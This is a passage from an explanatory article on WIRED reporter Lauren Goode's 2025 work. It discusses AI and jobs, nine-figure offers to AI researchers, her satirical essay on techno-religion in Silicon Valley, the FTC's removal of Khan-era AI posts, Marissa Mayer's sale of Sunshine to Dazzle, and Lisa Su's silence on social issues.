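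Goode's hope for specialists has held up better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster employment growth among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. But people who keep their jobs may still lose the part they liked. Another commenter on *Much Ado About Vibe Coding*, a developer for 15 years, compared himself to a baker whose shop now buys in its bread and has him check the loaves. He wrote that he hadn't been laid off, but "I've already sort of lost my job." Last, too, told Goode that he looked back fondly on the days when he was simply coding.

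### The $100 million hires

At the other end of the labor market, companies were competing for a few AI researchers. In their 2025 interview, Goode asked AMD's Lisa Su about nine-figure pay offers. Meta was then trying to hire rivals' staff with packages of $100 million. Burleigh (2025) reports in *AMD CEO won’t offer $100 million salaries to poach talent* that Su agreed competition was fierce and pay had to be "in the zip code", but said it mattered more that people believed in AMD's mission and didn't feel like "a cog in the wheel". She added that it was "not really about one person".

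Su's answer plays down money a little too much. She said that AMD's staff had done relatively well "because the stock's done okay", so they had a valuable financial reward as well as a mission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to existing staff.

By then, Meta had hired at least seven people from rival AI companies, according to Burleigh. Offers like these confirm that some specialists are in extraordinary demand, but they are poor evidence about whether AI will spare the much larger number of people in ordinary workplaces, as Goode hopes.

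## What does she say about founders, power and accountability?

Goode argues in *AI Is Not God*, her October 2025 WIRED essay, that Silicon Valley made a religion of its founders and is now doing the same with AI, which doesn't deserve it. Her news stories about powerful people and agencies establish what they did, sometimes before they had announced it, but don't propose a response.

### Three awakenings

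The essay's subheading, which Goode reposted on Bluesky, refers to "two techno-religious awakenings" in recent times and raises the question of whether a third is coming. In the first, during the 2010s, people treated technology as a religion and founders as its prophets. In the second, prominent technologists turned to Christianity, which Goode saw firsthand at a meeting of the ACTS 17 Collective. In the third, people would place their hopes in AI and later blame it.

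The essay is satire, so its tidy history shouldn't carry too much weight. But all three awakenings have real people in them.

Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving car technology, is probably the most literal case of a founder as prophet. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein describes how Levandowski registered a church, Way of the Future, for the worship of a "Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2020 a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google. Donald Trump, encouraged by the investor Peter Thiel and others, pardoned him before he served any of it. Uber, which had bought his company, paid most or all of his debts. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and announced its return in 2023.

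Thiel also had a part in the second awakening. TaxProf Blog's *Seeking God, or Peter Thiel, in Silicon Valley* (2025) quotes a New York Times report on a brunch where he spoke about miracles, forgiveness and Jesus to more than 220 people, mostly from technology and venture capital. Many told Michelle Stephens afterward that they hadn't known he was a Christian. Stephens, whose husband is a partner at Thiel's investment firm, started ACTS 17 the next year to bring influential people together to talk about Christian belief.

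The group's name stands for Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society and also refers to the Bible chapter in which Paul preaches to the intellectuals of Athens. Religion News Service's *Silicon Valley’s Christ-curious moment* describes founders and investors mingling over appetizers while a DJ plays remixed worship songs. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, has been one of the speakers.

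In September 2025 ACTS 17 hosted four lectures by Thiel on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. According to leaked transcripts, he suggested that regulating technology could help create a single world state. He gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone, as examples of "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Bradley Onishi, a scholar of religion, told Religion News Service that Thiel's Antichrist is basically the same as the evangelist Billy Graham's, but that it is notable who now listens. Many of the listeners build or fund technology, and it is hard to discuss a proposed AI law on its merits with someone who suspects its supporters of serving the Antichrist.

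It isn't clear how many people the second awakening has reached. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Bay Area adults who identify as Christian fell from 48 percent in 2014 to 46 percent in 2024. ACTS 17 began in 2024, so the figures would miss any later rise. Onishi thinks the revival is limited to "a certain social enclave". Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) relays a San Francisco Standard report that ordinary tech workers have since followed the famous names, looking for community, professional contacts and answers to questions that AI has raised. If that is right, AI is causing some of the second awakening as well as the third.

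Stephens holds a view close to the one in Goode's title. She told Religion News Service that many people in tech think they are building "the savior", which "makes them a god", and that somebody needs to address it. She wants them to put Jesus at the center of their work. Goode bases her argument on what AI is, so readers don't need religious faith to accept her conclusion.

The third awakening is harder to measure, because people in AI use religious words loosely. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse*, reports that a growing number of prominent tech figures describe AI in language once reserved for the divine. Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, reports that Sam Altman told developers in London that working on advanced AI feels like "being on the side of the angels". That could be a belief or a figure of speech. Labowe-Stoll also quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French company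 Mistral AI, as saying that AI is "about creating God". This is a poor example, because Mensch was criticizing the talk about AGI, and said he was an atheist and didn't believe in AGI either.

In The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus*, the podcaster Joe Rogan asks whether Jesus could return as an artificial intelligence, since "it reads your mind, and it loves you."

### Why she says AI isn't divine

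Goode's argument is short. People build AI from human data, and it makes mistakes, so it can't be a god.

This is a good answer to Rogan. A chatbot seems to read its user's mind, and can sound loving, because it has learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing. It also isn't all-knowing, since it can invent the addresses of newspaper articles.

It is a weaker answer to Levandowski, who claimed less for AI. He told WIRED in 2017 that AI wouldn't be a god that makes lightning or hurricanes. He had no other word for something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human". Human origins don't rule that out, since the engineers whose chess computer beat the world champion in 1997 couldn't have beaten him themselves. Mistakes don't rule it out either, because a system could be wrong fairly often and still be right more often than any person. A better reply is that intelligence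 doesn't make something worth worshipping, since a very intelligent machine might care about nobody or serve whoever owns it.

The essay therefore doesn't settle how capable or dangerous AI may become, and a satire about worship doesn't have to. Yudkowsky could accept all of Goode's argument, and so could someone who thinks AI will never be more than a handy office tool. Yudkowsky fears AI because he thinks it could become very powerful without being good, which is nearly the opposite of worshipping it.

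The essay's most useful point may be about blame. When a product does harm, people can normally ask who made it and who chose to use it. If they come to think of AI as a power with a will of its own, they may blame "the AI" for a rejected insurance claim and forget the insurer that installed it, which would benefit the insurer. Goode's mockery may help readers avoid this mistake, but the essay proposes no rule about who should pay for the harm.

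### Epstein's explanation

Goode draws on Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, who ministers to people without a religion. In an article from his book *Tech Agnostic*, Epstein wants to explain why the kinds of episodes Goode describes keep happening. He thinks people invent gods because life is short and mostly outside their control, and it comforts them to imagine that a greater force shares their logic and cares what they think. People in tech have the same fears, and some tell themselves "a story so big it makes religions of antiquity seem small".

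Epstein's best evidence is Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who believes that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Cannon told him that he sees the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, the point at which technology advances beyond human understanding, as the same thing. Cannon runs a company that sells health supplements, and at the time he was 48, the age at which his father had died of cancer. Epstein, whose own father died of cancer in his 50s, is sympathetic. Cannon fits the theory about death very well but fits Goode's sequence poorly, because his Christianity and his faith in technology arrived together as one belief.

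Epstein is less convincing about Roko's Basilisk, which he calls larger and more influential than Levandowski's church. It is a thought experiment from the online forum LessWrong about a future AI that tortures everyone who heard it might exist and didn't help build it. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and said it had done psychological damage to some readers. This is evidence that the idea frightened people, not that they worshipped anything, and Epstein admits that some who imagine such scenarios may be joking.

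His explanation gives people who want to live forever a reason to be suspicious of their own hopes for AI, but it doesn't show that those hopes are false. Someone who is afraid of dying may still be right that AI will find new medicines. Goode at least tries to show that something is wrong with the belief itself.

Her essay is more up to date than Epstein on attitudes to religion in tech. Epstein writes that "religion is a dirty word in tech", but by September 2025 Paul Taylor, a former Palo Alto pastor, was attending Thiel's lectures, astonished that everyone around him was talking openly about faith.

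### The posts that vanished

Columbia Journalism Review's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026) describes WIRED's staff as believing that technology journalism exists to hold the most powerful companies and people accountable for their decisions. Goode's clearest contribution to this accountability reporting in 2025 was about a government agency.

On October 20, Goode and her colleague Makena Kelly reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been removing posts about AI from its website. They dated from the time of Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden. Bellan (2025), in *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*, lists three:

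- "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI", from October 2023
- "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", from July 2024, about AI models that anyone can download and run
- "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", from January 3, 2025, less than three weeks before Trump took office.

The FTC gave no explanation for deleting the posts, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses*. An error message now appears in place of one of them.

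Common Dreams, a progressive news site, interprets the removal of the posts as an attempt by the Trump administration to silence warnings about AI. That explanation fits two of the posts, but not the one on open-weights models. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* says Khan's staff argued in that post for making AI models open, which the administration's own AI plan, published that July, also encouraged. Khan also had admirers among Republicans, including Vice President JD Vance.

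It seems more likely that the agency was removing Khan's work in general, regardless of what that work said about AI. WIRED had reported in March 2025 that the FTC had taken down four years of business guidance. According to Common Dreams, the missing pages included consumer advice on AI and information about privacy lawsuits against Amazon and Microsoft. Without an explanation from the agency, nobody outside it can be sure why the pages were removed.

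When the FTC deletes a blog post, companies lose a guide to what the agency will object to, and consumers lose a plain account of the risks. The law doesn't change, and the FTC can still sue a company that deceives its customers. Common Dreams calls the removals "potentially illegal". That may depend on whether the agency kept copies, because taking a page offline isn't the same as destroying a public record.

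FTC enforcement hasn't receded since then, according to Proskauer's *FTC Focus* (2026), a law firm's review of the first half of 2026. The review says the commission now takes a narrower view of its authority than it did under Biden, when it tested the limits of that authority on AI and other subjects. The deletions are consistent with that change, but they were a poor guide to how many cases the agency would bring.

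Goode and Kelly's story is valuable because almost nobody notices when a web page disappears, and the FTC was not drawing attention to it. They didn't propose a remedy, such as making agencies announce what they delete and why, but news stories usually don't.

### Selling a company to oneself

Three weeks earlier, Goode and Zoë Schiffer, another WIRED colleague, had broken the news that Marissa Mayer was dissolving her startup Sunshine after "seven rocky years". Its assets were going to Dazzle, a new AI company she had also founded. Iyer (2025), in *Marissa Mayer will close her old AI startup, sell assets to her*, writes that WIRED's story cited an email to Sunshine's shareholders. It also cited anonymous sources who said Dazzle was working on an AI personal assistant. All of Sunshine's employees were to move to Dazzle.

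The rocky years included the spring 2024 launch of a photo-sharing app called Shine. Mayer's co-founder quit about a week later, according to Albergotti (2024), in *Ex-Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer on her new photo app, souped up by*. People on X mocked the app's dated look and the very idea of launching a photo-sharing app in 2024.

The sale deserves attention because Mayer ran both companies, so she may not have pushed for a high price as a seller normally would. Sunshine's other investors have to make sure that the price is fair or that they get a share of the new company. Such a sale can be proper if they agree to it with full information.

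Mayer's official biography describes the end of Sunshine AI in more flattering terms than WIRED, whose headline used the word "dissolving". *Marissa Mayer*, on the website of Walmart, where she sits on the board, says that she led Sunshine AI until it "was acquired by Dazzle AI in 2025". This is accurate, and it sounds like a success. The biography's previous sentence names her as Dazzle's founder, but only readers who connect the two will realize that she sold the company to herself.

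Investors didn't hold Sunshine against Mayer for long. eWeek's *Ex-Yahoo CEO’s AI Startup Dazzle Raises $8M* (2025) reports that Dazzle raised $8 million at a $35 million valuation in December 2025, less than three months after the story. Kirsten Green of Forerunner Ventures, who has a record of spotting consumer brands early, led the round. This could be the faith in founders that Goode satirizes, or it could be ordinary venture capital, where most startups fail and investors often prefer someone who has run a company before. Mayer was an early Google employee and had run Yahoo, so her reputation didn't depend on a photo app. Goode and Schiffer reported the sale without saying how such deals should work.

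### What Lisa Su won't discuss

Unlike Thiel, who preaches to the industry, AMD's Lisa Su told Goode in their 2025 interview that "you won't see me weighing in on general social issues", according to PC Gamer. She stays out of them because she doesn't think that is where she adds value.

Su does talk about politics when it concerns chips, where AMD has both expertise and a financial interest. HotHardware's *AMD CEO Dr. Lisa Su Discusses NVIDIA Rivalry, AI Strategy And More* covers the same interview, in which she treats her part in trade policy as a responsibility and supports bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States "absolutely, 100%". She also argues that leaving AMD out of the AI market would be bad for the country.

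There is a decent case for this. Su knows a lot about semiconductors but has no special authority on issues like immigration, about which AMD's employees and shareholders presumably disagree. People who dislike the treatment of founders as prophets should also be glad when a chief executive declines that role.

But her silence also has a drawback. Chief executives have better access to politicians than their employees do, and if they use it only to discuss trade and factories, politicians will hear little about anything else. Silence also keeps a company from offending a government whose export rules determine where it can sell.

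Goode got Su's position on the record, which is about as much as an interviewer can do when an executive won't discuss a subject. HumanX also lists her for a 2026 conference session on AI hardware with Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer. In an interview or on stage, the guest decides how much to say. The FTC and Sunshine stories depended less on anyone's willingness to talk, because Goode and her colleagues could point to missing web pages in the FTC story and a shareholder email in the Sunshine story.

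Su's reason for staying out of social issues is weakest where AMD's own products contribute to the problem. Goode had asked her about convincing fakes, and AMD sells chips that can generate them, so as chief executive Su does have something to add on that subject.
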